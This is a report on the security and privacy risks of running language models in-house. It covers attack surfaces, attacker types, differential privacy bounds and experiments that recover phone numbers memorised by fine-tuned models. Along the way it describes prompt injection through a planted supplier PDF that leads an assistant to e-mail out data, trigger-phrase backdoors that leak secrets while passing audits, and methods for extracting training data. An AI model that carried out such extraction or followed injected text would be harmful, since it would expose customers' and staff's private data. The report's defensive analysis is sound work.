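# Security Risks of Running AI Language Models Inside an Organisation

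## The parts of a local deployment and who can attack it

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Most organisations use one as a service. Their staff send questions and any attached documents over the internet to a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, whose machines compute the answer. In a local deployment, the organisation instead runs a language model on machines it controls, either on its premises or on rented servers. It usually starts from an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

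### Why organisations keep the model in-house

Organisations run models locally mostly to keep data confidential. A provider's servers have to process a prompt in readable form to answer it. The security researcher Olejnik argues in *Online inference with LLMs is a security and privacy risk* that customers can hardly check a provider's promise not to train on what they send. Contracts, regulation or national security also forbid some organisations to send certain data out at all. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) adds a concern particular to governments, that records held abroad may come under foreign law. Cryptography could in principle let a provider compute on text it cannot read. But *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) assessed 50 defences for model services and found no cryptographic or hardware protection against the provider that a customer could adopt without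 the provider's help.

The customer must then rely on the contract, and contracts vary widely. Morgan (2026), in *I'm the cofounder of the world's largest platform to run open models*, describes services that charge less in return for the right to train on customers' data, others that store nothing, and a grey area of providers that keep data for some days. Morgan runs Ollama, which makes software for running models locally, and so has an interest in the comparison. As of November 2026, according to its *Covered Models* page, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from its strongest models for at least 30 days, whichever cloud platform the customer buys them through, with a temporary exception for some eligible customers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible customers that the company keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request,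 except for images flagged as possible child abuse material. If a provider stores nothing, the remaining reasons to deploy locally are that the provider still has the data while processing it and that the customer may not believe the promise.

Cost matters too, though estimates depend heavily on what they include. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (2026) considers a hypothetical hospital that sends 648,000 requests a day. The hospital would pay $900,000 a year at the prices of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, or a one-off $150,000 for a server that could handle the same load. The server figure excludes staff and electricity. *Thomson* (2026) describes a real organisation whose in-house system had handled more than 40 million requests since April 2026. Running one model, GLM-5.2, on that system cost 19.7% less than using outside hosts.

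It is hard to say how common local deployment is. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* cites the market researcher IDC, which put on-premises equipment at 15.9% of global spending on AI infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025, but that share excludes rented servers. Morgan reports that 85% of Fortune 500 companies have Ollama installed on desktops, but the companies themselves may not have decided to install it.

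### What the operator takes on

An organisation that leaves a provider has to patch the servers, watch for intruders and decide who may look at stored conversations, all of which the provider's staff did before. In *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026), Rob Gregory, chief information security officer at the advisory company Optiv, describes this as "trading control for responsibility". *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of language models that analyse computer logs, lists the address at which the model answers requests, the retrieval software, and the stored prompts, documents and outputs as the parts that then need securing.

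Much of this is ordinary IT work. The US standards body NIST, in *COSAiS Use Cases*, describes an AI system's security as closely intertwined with that of its infrastructure, so an unpatched operating system or a weak administrator password endangers an assistant much as it would a payroll database. The work also continues for as long as the service runs. *Towards Democratized Academic LLM Hosting* (2026), a study of Dutch institutions, found that local hosting needs funding, staff, monitoring and a long-term owner, and it warns that deployment alone does not give institutions sovereignty.

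A system's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can send something into it or get something out of it. Local deployment removes the connection to the provider from that surface but adds other points, which are easiest to see by following a single question through the system.

### One question on its way through the system

This section and later ones use an invented example, an engineering firm of 2,000 staff that runs an assistant on its own server. The firm has trained the assistant's model further on several years of support tickets, in which customers report faults and staff reply. The assistant searches a shared drive of contracts, drawings and correspondence, and it can send e-mail. Such an assistant does not necessarily need specialised hardware. *Viability and Performance of a Private LLM Server for SMBs* (2025) benchmarks a 30-billion-parameter model on a server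 built around a single consumer graphics card, though a firm of this size would probably want something larger.

An engineer asks the assistant which seal the firm fitted to a client's pumps and whether that seal has failed before. The engineer also tells it to e-mail the answer to the client's site manager.

The engineer submits the question through the application, here a web page on the company network. The question is plain text that already includes a client's name and hints at a fault. The application adds the earlier conversation, the engineer's identity and the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions written by the firm's developers. Developers sometimes put passwords or confidential rules in the system prompt. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) advise against this in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, because users may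 get the model to repeat its instructions.

The application sends the request to a gateway, a program that passes requests from many applications to several models. The gateway holds both the readable text of every department's requests and the credentials for every model behind it.

Next comes the retrieval system, which searches internal documents for each question and gives the model the passages it finds (engineers call the technique retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). The preparation happened earlier. Software cut the documents on the shared drive into passages and computed an embedding for each one: a list of numbers, often several hundred or a few thousand of them, that represents the passage's meaning. A database called a vector store holds the embeddings and usually the passages themselves. When the engineer's question arrives, the system computes its embedding $q$ and looks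 for passages whose embeddings $d$ point in nearly the same direction, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

A value near 1 indicates similar meaning, so a question about seals can retrieve a passage about gaskets. The few highest-scoring passages go into the prompt as plain text.

The vector store is in effect a second copy of the shared drive, and the drive's access rules apply to it only if somebody has copied them over. Deleting the passages and keeping only the embeddings would not make the store harmless, because embeddings are not encryption. Zhou and colleagues cite several attacks that turn embeddings back into text close to the original.

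The assembled prompt reaches the inference server, the program that loads the model and answers requests, such as Ollama, vLLM or llama.cpp. The server splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It stores intermediate results for every token in the graphics processor's memory, in the key-value cache, and may reuse them when another request begins with the same text. The second request then runs faster, so a person who can time requests can test guesses about what somebody else sent. Some installations also move the cache to ordinary storage, where anyone who can read it may be able to reconstruct the prompt.

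The model itself is a file of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusted. Given the tokens so far, the weights $\theta$ determine a probability $p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$ for every possible next token. The server picks one, appends it and repeats. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on an organisation's own data. In its usual form it adjusts the weights so as to lower

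$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

over the text of the support tickets, which amounts to making those tickets more probable as output. Mostly the model picks up patterns that many tickets share, such as how staff describe a leaking seal. It can also store details of particular tickets, a customer's phone number for instance, and researchers call this memorisation. Nobody can open the weights file and read a ticket in it, though a suitable question may still bring one out. The training file, meanwhile, is a plain-text copy of the tickets that the firm may well have forgotten to delete.

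To send the e-mail, the model writes a tool call, which is a short structured text that names the tool, the recipient and the message. A model connected to tools in this way is called an agent. The application reads the tool call and sends the message from the firm's mail account. Private text leaves the organisation at this step, and the tool call does not show whether the recipient's address came from the engineer or from a passage on the shared drive.

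Hashemi Natanzi and Tang want operators to keep a log of retrieved documents, tool arguments and user approvals as well as prompts and answers, so that they can detect and contain a failure. But their survey also lists logs that contain secrets as a failure, and the Dutch study notes that keeping prompts and conversations can create new obligations under the GDPR, the European data protection law. The log is probably the most convenient part of the system for a thief, since it can hold the question, the contract passages and the e-mail in readable form, with names and times attached.

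One sentence from the pump contract is now on the drive, in the vector store, in an e-mail, in a log and perhaps in a cache. If the firm deletes the contract, the other copies remain. Protecting one copy does little for the others, which is why Hashemi Natanzi and Tang insist that any privacy test specify where the data is. A defence against memorisation, for example, does not stop a retrieval system from showing people more than they should see.

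### Five attackers

Zhou and colleagues sort attackers on model services into six classes by the boundary each one crosses, while Hashemi Natanzi and Tang sort them into seven by access. An organisation that runs its own model can use a shorter list. One of the six classes is the provider or an intermediary, who can see every prompt and answer. In a local deployment there is no provider, but the firm's own administrators can see every prompt and answer.

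If the server doesn't require an account, an outsider who reaches it over a network can query the model, use up computing time and try known flaws in the software. Local deployments can be exposed in this way because a rented server may have a public address, and internet scans do find model servers that accept requests from anyone. Through an exposed inference server, the outsider can query the fine-tuned model and perhaps recover pieces of the tickets, but can reach the shared drive only if the vector store or application is also exposed.

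An ordinary user of the assistant has a valid login and sees only its answers. At the engineering firm, this might be a contractor on a three-month job or an intruder with the contractor's password. The user can ask thousands of questions and compare the replies. One aim is extraction, which means recovering private text from the model or the retrieval system through the assistant's answers. A more modest aim is membership inference, which means working out whether a given record was in the training data. Sometimes the user needs no skill, because the retrieval system ignores the drive's permissions and a routine question brings up a salary file.

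An attacker who can get text into the assistant's documents does not need to use the assistant. For example, a supplier sends the firm a quotation as a PDF, an employee saves it to the shared drive, and weeks later the retrieval system puts a passage from it into an engineer's prompt. If the passage contains a command, the model may carry it out. This is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text it was given only as material to work on. Zhou and colleagues explain that the developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved passages all reach the model as tokens in one sequence, and nothing in current models enforces the distinction between them. The attacker does not see the model's answer, so stealing data this way also requires a means of sending it out, such as the assistant's e-mail tool. Security engineers call such an assistant a confused deputy because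 it uses the user's authority for someone else's purpose.

A supplier of models or software can attack before anyone uses the assistant. The firm downloads the weights, the inference server and many supporting packages, and inspects few of them closely. Some model files contain code that runs when a server loads them, and researchers cited by Zhou and colleagues found malicious examples on Hugging Face, the public site where developers share models. A tampered model can also behave normally until a particular phrase appears. An intruder who takes over an honest supplier's account can carry out the same attacks.

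The last kind of attacker already has access to the machine, either as an insider or as another user of the same hardware. An administrator can copy the weights, the log or the vector store without querying the model. Another customer renting part of the same server should not be able to open those files, but may learn something from timing or from data leaked by the graphics processor. Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Middle*, list both among the threats to real systems, and consider separate instances of the model safer than a shared one, though they cost more. A firm with its own server does not share it with other customers, but its personnel department and its contractors may well share a cache.

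A capable attacker can start in one of these positions and move to another. For example, someone with no access could plant a PDF that gets the assistant to e-mail them an administrator's password, which would give them nearly the same access as an insider.

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about these attackers comes in several kinds, which are poor substitutes for one another. A theoretical result sets a limit that holds for any attacker wherever its assumptions do, but the limit may be far from what happens in a typical system. Laboratory experiments show that an attack works on a particular model with particular data, often with planted secrets and more access than a real attacker would have. They cannot show how often anyone tries it. A vulnerability report establishes that a certain version of a program has a security flaw. A scan estimates how many machines run that version or respond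 to requests from strangers, but it doesn't show whether anybody broke in. Evidence of break-ins comes from intrusion records, which are available only from victims who noticed and were willing to publish, or from decoy servers that researchers set up to be attacked. Trials on people measure how many recipients fall for a deceptive message under set conditions, which may differ from a normal working day. Surveys rely on what organisations report about themselves, so they miss thefts that the organisations never detected. In the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues coded, most of them about cloud services, researchers tested defences on production services less than half as often as they tested attacks, so the evidence that an attack works on a real product is often better than the evidence that anything stops it.

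## What theory says about how much a model can leak

Suppose the engineering firm has fine-tuned its model on its support tickets, one of which contains a customer's mobile number. The model may have memorised the ticket, an attacker may be able to tell that the ticket was in the training data, and an attacker may be able to recover the number. Any of these can be nearly certain while another is close to impossible, though people often treat them as one claim.

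### Memorisation, membership and extraction

Memorisation concerns the weights. A strict definition compares models trained with and without the record. Let $h$ be a score between 0 and 1, such as the probability a model gives to the text of record $x$, and let $A$ be the training procedure, which involves some randomness. The memorisation of $x$ is the average difference

$$\operatorname{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[h(A(D\cup\{x\}),x)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[h(A(D\cup\{x'\}),x)\big]$$

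where $D$ is the rest of the training data and $x'$ is some other record in the place of $x$. The second term is there because a model can give high probability to text it never saw, such as a stock closing phrase. Retraining for every record costs too much, so researchers usually compare with a reference model instead. The choice of reference decides what counts as memorised, as Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, point out. Against a general-purpose model, the firm's house style would count. Against a model trained on the other half of the tickets, only what is peculiar to particular tickets would.

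In membership inference, the attacker has a candidate record and tries to determine whether the model was trained on it. Researchers report the true positive rate (the share of training records the attacker correctly identifies) at a given false positive rate (the share of other records the attacker wrongly picks out). The attacker learns only a yes or no, but that can be harmful if the record is a complaint that a client has denied making.

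An attacker who extracts a record gets content they did not have. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) distinguishes extraction, which concerns a model's outputs, from memorisation, which concerns the model itself. A model will not output everything it has memorised, and training text in an output does not prove memorisation, because the model may have predicted it well. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often such predictions occur in OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They gave the model the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next ten tokens exactly. It did so for passages outside its training data about 24% as often as for passages inside, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were good guesses.

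### Exposure and repeated sampling

A developer can test for memorisation by planting a canary, an artificial secret, in the training data. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of financial news and trained a model on it. They then ranked the sentence against the same sentence with other numbers, by the probability the model gave to each. The planted number came first. Their exposure score turns such a rank into bits:

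$$\text{exposure}=\log_2|\mathcal{R}|-\log_2(\text{rank})$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidates. If the candidates are a billion nine-digit numbers, a canary ranked first has the maximum exposure of about 29.9, and each one-point drop in exposure doubles the number of candidates an attacker would have to try. A model that had learned nothing would give a typical canary an exposure of about 1, because a random position is on average halfway down the list. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (Jagielski, 2023) recommends comparing any reported exposure with that baseline.

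A sentence can rank first and still have a low probability. The top-ranked sentence had a probability of $2^{-14.63}$, or about 1 in 25,000, even though it was 15 times as likely as the runner-up. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) therefore measures recovery separately from exposure.

What matters for extraction is the probability $p$ that one answer contains the secret, and how often the attacker can ask. Over $n$ independent attempts, the chance of seeing the secret at least once is

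$$1-(1-p)^n$$

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single attempt can fail to extract a passage that repeated attempts would recover. The researchers prompted the research model Pythia 12B with the first 50 tokens of a training passage. When the model always chose its most probable next token, it went wrong at the 37th, where the correct token ranked second, and did not return to the passage. When it instead chose each token at random in proportion to its probability, it produced the whole continuation 16.2% of the time. At that rate, an attacker would need about six attempts on average to extract the continuation, and 17 for a 95% chance of extracting it at least once. If the target is a phone number, the attacker can find out which attempt was right by calling the numbers.

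Attackers who control the sampling settings may succeed even more often. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) derives an upper limit on their chance of success per attempt, $\prod_t 1/r_t$, where $r_t$ is the rank of the correct token at position $t$. In the Pythia example, every correct token ranks first except one, which ranks second, so the limit is one half. A chat page usually hides these settings, but someone who reaches the inference server directly can often choose them.

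At the other extreme, Cooper and colleagues found book passages that Llama 3.1 70B had demonstrably memorised, but to which it assigned probabilities as low as about $10^{-27}$. At a million attempts a second, the model would take about 30 trillion years on average to produce a passage that unlikely. They would call a text extractable only if the model has memorised it and will almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of queries.

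### When the measures disagree

Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) prove in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* that the usual memorisation scores do not limit extractability, and that extractability does not limit the scores. They construct an example model for each case.

In the first, they trained Pythia-410m so that each planted secret was one of 256 almost equally probable alternatives. A membership test separated the secrets from unseen text perfectly. But an attacker allowed 16 guesses found the secret in only 1 of 16 cases, no better than guessing at random among the 256. The construction is artificial, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces anything like it.

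The second is more worrying for an organisation that hires someone else to do its fine-tuning. Che and colleagues trained two models to give out a secret after a reserved trigger phrase. Prompting with the phrase recovered the secret at least 98% of the time, while prompting with the text that would naturally precede the secret recovered nothing. An auditor who used the natural text would therefore pass the model. When the secret was only one or two tokens long, most standard membership tests found only 8% to 23% of the secrets at a 5% false positive rate. One stronger test, which trains comparison models, found them all. The attack requires control of the training run, so a customer who can only slip a ticket into the file could not carry it out in this form.

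### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one training record can change what a model does. A training procedure $A$ satisfies it with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ if, for any two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and for every possible set of outcomes $S$,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta$$

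An event can be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely with the record as without it, plus a small allowance $\delta$. In the usual method, the training software calculates how each example would change the weights, scales down any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total. The scaling limits how much one record can affect the weights, and the noise hides most of the remaining effect.

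The definition covers every event, so we can choose the one we fear, that the attacker ends up with the secret. Write $\kappa$ for the chance that the attacker would guess it from a model trained without the record. Che and colleagues prove that

$$\Pr[\text{extraction}]\le e^{\varepsilon}\kappa+\delta$$

Take $\varepsilon=5$, $\delta=10^{-5}$ and a secret that an attacker would guess once in a million tries. Since $e^5\approx148.4$,

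$$148.4\times10^{-6}+10^{-5}\approx1.6\times10^{-4}$$

The attacker succeeds with probability at most about 1.6 in 10,000. This limit holds however many prompts the attacker sends, and even if they steal the weights, because nothing done to a finished model can weaken the guarantee. More final guesses do raise the limit. With ten, $\kappa$ rises to $10^{-5}$ and the limit to about 1.5 in 1,000.

The allowance $\delta$ should be well below one divided by the number of records. If the firm had 200,000 tickets and set $\delta$ to $10^{-5}$, a procedure that published each ticket in full with probability $10^{-5}$ would satisfy the definition, and would publish two tickets on average. Real training methods don't behave like this, but the definition alone does not exclude it.

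The same parameters protect much less against membership inference. Ignoring $\delta$, an attack's true positive rate is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its false positive rate. At $\varepsilon=5$ and a false positive rate of 1%, this bound is 148%, which is above 100% and so imposes no limit. A firm that promised customers that nobody could tell whether their tickets were in the training data would need a far smaller $\varepsilon$ than one worried only about long random passwords.

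Canaries can show that a privacy claim is false, for instance because the training software has a bug. Jagielski derives $\varepsilon\ge\ln 2\times(\text{median exposure}-1)$, so a median exposure clearly above 8.2 would contradict a claim of $\varepsilon=5$, allowing for sampling error. If the tester planted each canary ten times, they have to divide the resulting bound on $\varepsilon$ by ten. A low exposure does not prove that the claim is true.

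### Secrets that are easy to guess

Liu and colleagues argue that differential privacy neither implies nor requires protection against extraction, which seems to contradict the bound above. They reason that differential privacy limits a ratio, whereas the harm from extraction depends on the absolute probability that the model outputs the text. For example, a model can recite a famous poem whether or not one particular copy was in its training data.

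Their proof that private training can leave text extractable compares two upper limits, which does not by itself show that any model reaches them, but the poem shows that the conclusion is correct. Che and colleagues explain that this is consistent with the bound because any secret that a model trained with differential privacy leaks more often than a chosen level of risk must have been fairly easy to guess beforehand. In a simulation at $\varepsilon=1$, an attacker with four guesses recovered a predictable secret 41% of the time, but would have guessed it 35.5% of the time with no access to the data. The attacker recovered a random secret with 1,024 possible values about 1% of the time.

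The limit on the firm's risk depends heavily on $\kappa$, which has to include whatever the attacker already knows. With $\varepsilon=5$ and a target risk of 1 in 1,000, $\kappa$ must be below roughly 1 in 150,000. A random seven-digit number meets this requirement. If the attacker knows all but the last four digits, $\kappa$ is 1 in 10,000 and the limit on the risk rises to about 1.5%. The risk is higher still for an e-mail address of the form firstname.surname, since an attacker who knows the name can easily guess the address without the model.

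### Secrets that occur in many records

The guarantee covers one record at a time. A customer who regularly reports faults may have the same phone number in 50 tickets, and removing each ticket from the training set can multiply the probability by up to $e^{\varepsilon}$. For $k$ records, the exponent therefore becomes $k\varepsilon$, and the allowance $\delta$ also grows. This rule is called group privacy.

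With 50 records and $\varepsilon=5$, the exponent is 250. Since $e^{250}$ is about $10^{108}$, the bound allows any probability up to 1 and so guarantees no protection. For the one-in-a-million secret, this happens with only three records. Two records raise the limit from 1.6 in 10,000 to about 2.4%, and a third raises it above 100%. To keep a total exponent of 5 over 50 records, the firm would have to train with $\varepsilon=0.1$, which requires far more noise and would probably make the model much worse. Deleting duplicate tickets helps only a little, because the 50 tickets may be about 50 different faults.

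The firm could instead treat everything about one customer as a single record and limit that record's influence on the model. This also requires more noise, and it doesn't cover a customer's number that appears in someone else's ticket.

Secrets can stay protected even when the theoretical bound is too weak to guarantee it, so protection of repeated secrets has to be shown by testing. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, recovered no secrets at $\varepsilon=5$, even those repeated 50 times, though they caution that stronger attacks might succeed.

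### Passages in the model's input

None of this protects files on the shared drive, because their text reaches the model only after training has ended. Models are also very good at repeating their input. When Cooper and colleagues asked a version of OLMo 2 to repeat passages, it did so equally well whether or not it had been trained on them.

Suppose a contractor asks the assistant a question $q$. The system retrieves some passages $c$ that the contractor may read and one passage $z$, a salary list, that they may not. The developers have added an instruction $s$ to keep salaries secret. The model draws its answer $y$ from

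$$p_\theta(y\mid s,q,c,z)$$

The salary list is one of the inputs, so changing a figure in it can change the answer. The instruction is also an input and may make disclosure rare, but the model's computation doesn't force the probabilities to stay the same when $z$ changes. The contractor can also rephrase the question as often as the system permits, and by the formula for repeated sampling, more attempts give them a better chance of learning the figure.

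If the system removes the salary list before it builds the prompt, the model draws from $p_\theta(y\mid s,q,c)$ instead. That distribution is the same whatever the list contains, so the answer cannot reveal the list's contents. In differential privacy terms, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero for that answer. This holds for any model and any wording of the question.

It does assume that $z$ cannot reach the model by any other route. The firm must not have fine-tuned the model on the list, and no permitted document or earlier message may quote it. The choice of $c$ must not depend on the list either. If the system picks the five best passages and only then deletes the forbidden ones, a contractor who receives four can infer that a relevant forbidden passage exists. The system therefore has to check reading rights before it ranks the passages, and this check is only as reliable as its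 record of who may read what.

Adding noise to the retrieved passages would not be a good substitute. Differential privacy would make the answer nearly the same with or without any one document, but an engineer who asks which seal the firm fitted needs an answer that depends on one contract.

### What the mathematics leaves out

Differential privacy was designed for a narrower problem than securing a server. Dwork, in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, describes it as dealing with the risk that remains in publishing statistics even when an organisation has solved access control and information flow control. A firm running its own model has usually solved neither. Whatever the value of $\varepsilon$, a thief can copy the training file or the log without using the model. If a flaw in the inference server lets an outsider read its memory, neither the privacy bound nor the argument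 about retrieval applies, since each describes only what the model's outputs can reveal.

NIST drew this dependence as a pyramid when it announced the draft of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). The value of $\varepsilon$ is at the top, and below it are factors that can undermine it, including poor security.

A model trained with differential privacy can still leak confidential information, even when the guarantee holds and nobody breaks in. The guarantee covers what is particular to one record, so the model can still learn what many records share. If hundreds of tickets show that one of the firm's seals fails in salt water, the model may well learn this and reveal it to a competitor. The guarantee also does not stop an attacker from combining harmless answers with public information to work out whom they concern.

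## Experiments on recovering private data from fine-tuned models

An organisation that fine-tunes a model without differential privacy has no mathematically proven limit on what an attacker can recover from the weights, so it has to rely on experiments. Researchers fine-tune a model on data that contains known secrets and then try to recover them.

### How fine-tuning stores a detail

Suppose one of the engineering firm's tickets reads "Jane Doe called about a leaking seal, please ring her back on", followed by a mobile number. Fine-tuning trains the model to give each token of the ticket a higher probability, given the tokens before it. Hundreds of other tickets help the model predict "leaking seal", but nothing else helps it predict the digits, so it can only get better at predicting them by associating them with the words that come before.

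Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained a model on synthetic job applications. Each applicant had a portal number that could be derived from other details in the application, using a rule the text never stated. When the rule was simple, the model learned it and memorised almost nothing about individual applicants, but when the rule was too hard to learn, the model memorised which number belonged to whom.

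An attacker who knows the words before a phone number in the training data can send them to the model and let it continue. If the model always picks the most probable next token, it outputs the number whenever each of the number's tokens ranks first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues recount that a team led by Carlini extracted verbatim training text from OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2021 using only prompts.

Many of the experiments below use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little computing power. It leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, which is still more than large enough to store private data such as phone numbers.

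### How many repetitions it takes

Noor and colleagues measured how many times a secret has to appear in the training data before an attacker can recover it. They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on 75,000 examples of three tasks: sorting news by topic, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and listing the personal data in a text. They added 800 e-mail addresses and phone numbers to these examples, each with the text that originally came before it. Some appeared once in the training file, others 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. The attacker supplied the preceding text and succeeded if the right address or number appeared anywhere in the model's answer.

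They trained each model in the ordinary way and again with gradient clipping, which limits each example's effect on the weights as differentially private training does, but without the noise. These are the percentages of secrets recovered, averaged over three training runs:

| Model | Training | 1 copy | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | Half recovered at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | ordinary | 0 | 0.2 | 16.4 | 64.4 | 94.7 | 100 | 10 copies |
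| | clipped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 38.7 | 100 | 50 copies |
| Gemma-2-2B | ordinary | 0.8 | 9.1 | 46.9 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 100 | 10 copies |
| | clipped | 0 | 0.4 | 5.1 | 40.8 | 93.0 | 100 | 20 copies |
| Gemma-3-1B | ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 7.7 | 61.7 | 50 copies |
| | clipped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 5.7 | 83.3 | 50 copies |
| VaultGemma-1B | ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.3 | 45.8 | not reached |
| | clipped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 45.0 | not reached |

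Recovery rises steeply over a fairly narrow range of repetitions, and the range differs between models. Each repetition level used different secrets, which could have distorted the curves, so the researchers also trained Gemma-2 on the same 50 secrets at five of the levels. Recovery rose from zero with one copy of each secret to 36% with five copies and 98% with fifty.

Clipping delayed extraction in Llama and Gemma-2 but didn't prevent it. With 50 copies in the training data, it made no difference to three of the models, and Gemma-3 leaked more with clipping than without. A firm whose regular customers appear in dozens of tickets would gain little from clipping.

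How much a model leaks depends on its training settings, so the table does not reliably separate safe models from unsafe ones. VaultGemma looks safest, but its differential privacy guarantee covers only the pretraining data. In a second set of runs, with training settings chosen separately for each model's task performance, VaultGemma leaked 96% of the secrets that occurred ten times, up from none in the first set. Gemma-3 leaked 30% of those that occurred only once, though this figure varied widely between runs.

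It is also hard to predict which records will leak. Across the ordinary and clipped runs combined, the exposure score ranked a recovered secret above an unrecovered one 69% of the time, and a recent membership test did so 54% of the time, where chance would give 50%. An auditor therefore has to attempt the extraction rather than rely on these scores.

### Phone numbers that occur once

Another experiment contradicts the reassuring zeros in the first column of the table. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, fine-tuned two small models on about 19,000 e-mails from Enron, the collapsed American energy company whose correspondence is public. These included 2,000 distinct e-mails with phone numbers, half of which occurred once and the rest two to five times. Given the text before a number that occurred once, Llama-3.2-1B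 completed the number correctly in 33.5% of cases and Qwen-2.5-1.5B in 44.8%. For numbers that occurred five times, the rates were 73.6% and 94.4%.

Noor and colleagues used the same Llama model and recovered no single-copy secrets from it. Differences in training settings probably explain much of the gap. Al Sahili and colleagues used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) 20 times as high, and adjusted the weights after every 4 examples instead of every 64. The data may also have contributed, because Enron's e-mails have been public for years and some of the numbers may have been in the models' pretraining data. The published rates include any numbers the models could have completed without fine-tuning.

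An attacker who extracts a number still has to work out whether it is correct. Al Sahili and colleagues found that the probability the model gave to the number was a good guide. Both models gave a correct number a higher probability than a wrong one about 91% of the time. More elaborate membership tests did little or no better. The attacker needs to see the probabilities, which an inference server may return on request.

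### Training choices that increase memorisation

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues varied one training setting at a time, using student essays with labelled personal details, synthetic job applications, and medical cases with invented patient numbers. They scored how well an attacker could tell the secrets in the training data from similar secrets the model had never seen, from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfectly), rather than counting extracted secrets.

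The models memorised more the longer they were trained. Developers usually use early stopping, which means they track the loss on held-out text (a measure of how badly the model predicts it) and keep the version with the lowest loss. Across 35 pairs of runs on the job applications, the early-stopped model gave the secrets in its training data 2.6 times the probability it gave to unseen ones. After longer training, the ratio was about 112. Early stopping therefore prevents much of the memorisation, but not all of it.

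The part of a record that a model cannot predict from the rest tends to be the private part. In one test, 20 of 2,000 training records asked for an applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the application. The model memorised these 20 almost perfectly while its overall loss looked healthy. When it was trained on the 20 records alone, it reached its lowest loss after one pass and training stopped. When it was trained on all 2,000, the ordinary records kept improving the loss for several more passes, and the model saw the 20 random numbers again on each one. A phone number in a support ticket carries the same risk, because training continues while the model is still learning the rest of the ticket.

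Small training sets and high learning rates also increased memorisation. Among models that had reached the same training loss, those trained at a higher learning rate had memorised more, so faster training alone does not account for the effect. The researchers could not explain it, but it fits the gap between the two Llama experiments. As a simple precaution, the firm could use the lowest learning rate that gives adequate results.

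### Private training and its cost

In Noor and colleagues' experiments, adding noise changed the results far more than clipping did. With differentially private training at $\varepsilon=5$, none of their 9,600 attempts recovered a secret. Ten random attempts at each secret also recovered none, as did a smaller test at $\varepsilon=3$ and $\varepsilon=8$. For secrets with 50 copies, there were 240 attempts per model, too few to rule out a true success rate of about 1%. There is also no useful privacy bound for secrets with that many copies.

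Accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 79% to 47% in Llama, from 87% to 74% in Gemma-2 and from 75% to 58% in Gemma-3. VaultGemma fell from 54% to 32%, which is no better than guessing (about 33%). Accuracy at sorting news fell less in most of the models. In the runs with separately chosen settings, Gemma-2's accuracy fell only from 87% to 79% and it still leaked nothing, so poor tuning may explain much of the lost accuracy.

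Ustaomeroglu and colleagues are more pessimistic, concluding that differential privacy removes most of the benefit of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a very small model on the essays cut its loss on unseen essays from 3.9 to about 3.5. Private training at $\varepsilon=8$ reduced it only to 3.73, less than half the improvement.

Both teams found that private training at tight settings brought leakage close to chance. They differ on how much it reduced the models' performance, probably mainly because their training sets differed in size. Private training adds noise scaled to the largest effect one record may have, so with fewer records, the noise obscures more of what they have in common. Noor and colleagues trained on about 83,000 examples. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used about 3,300 essays, 2,000 job applications and, in the medical test, 20 cases, a number so small that differential privacy has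 almost no chance of working.

The experiments also measured usefulness differently. Accuracy stays the same as long as the right label ranks first, whereas the loss rises whenever the model assigns a lower probability to any correct token. Even so, private training could reduce accuracy substantially in the larger experiment. On the sentence task, Llama lost about two thirds of its lead over guessing, and Gemma-2 lost about a quarter. The firm's 200,000 tickets are more like the larger dataset, but its assistant writes whole answers, for which the loss may be the better measure. The firm would have to try private training on its own data to find out how much usefulness its assistant would lose.

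### Penalising only what is peculiar to a record

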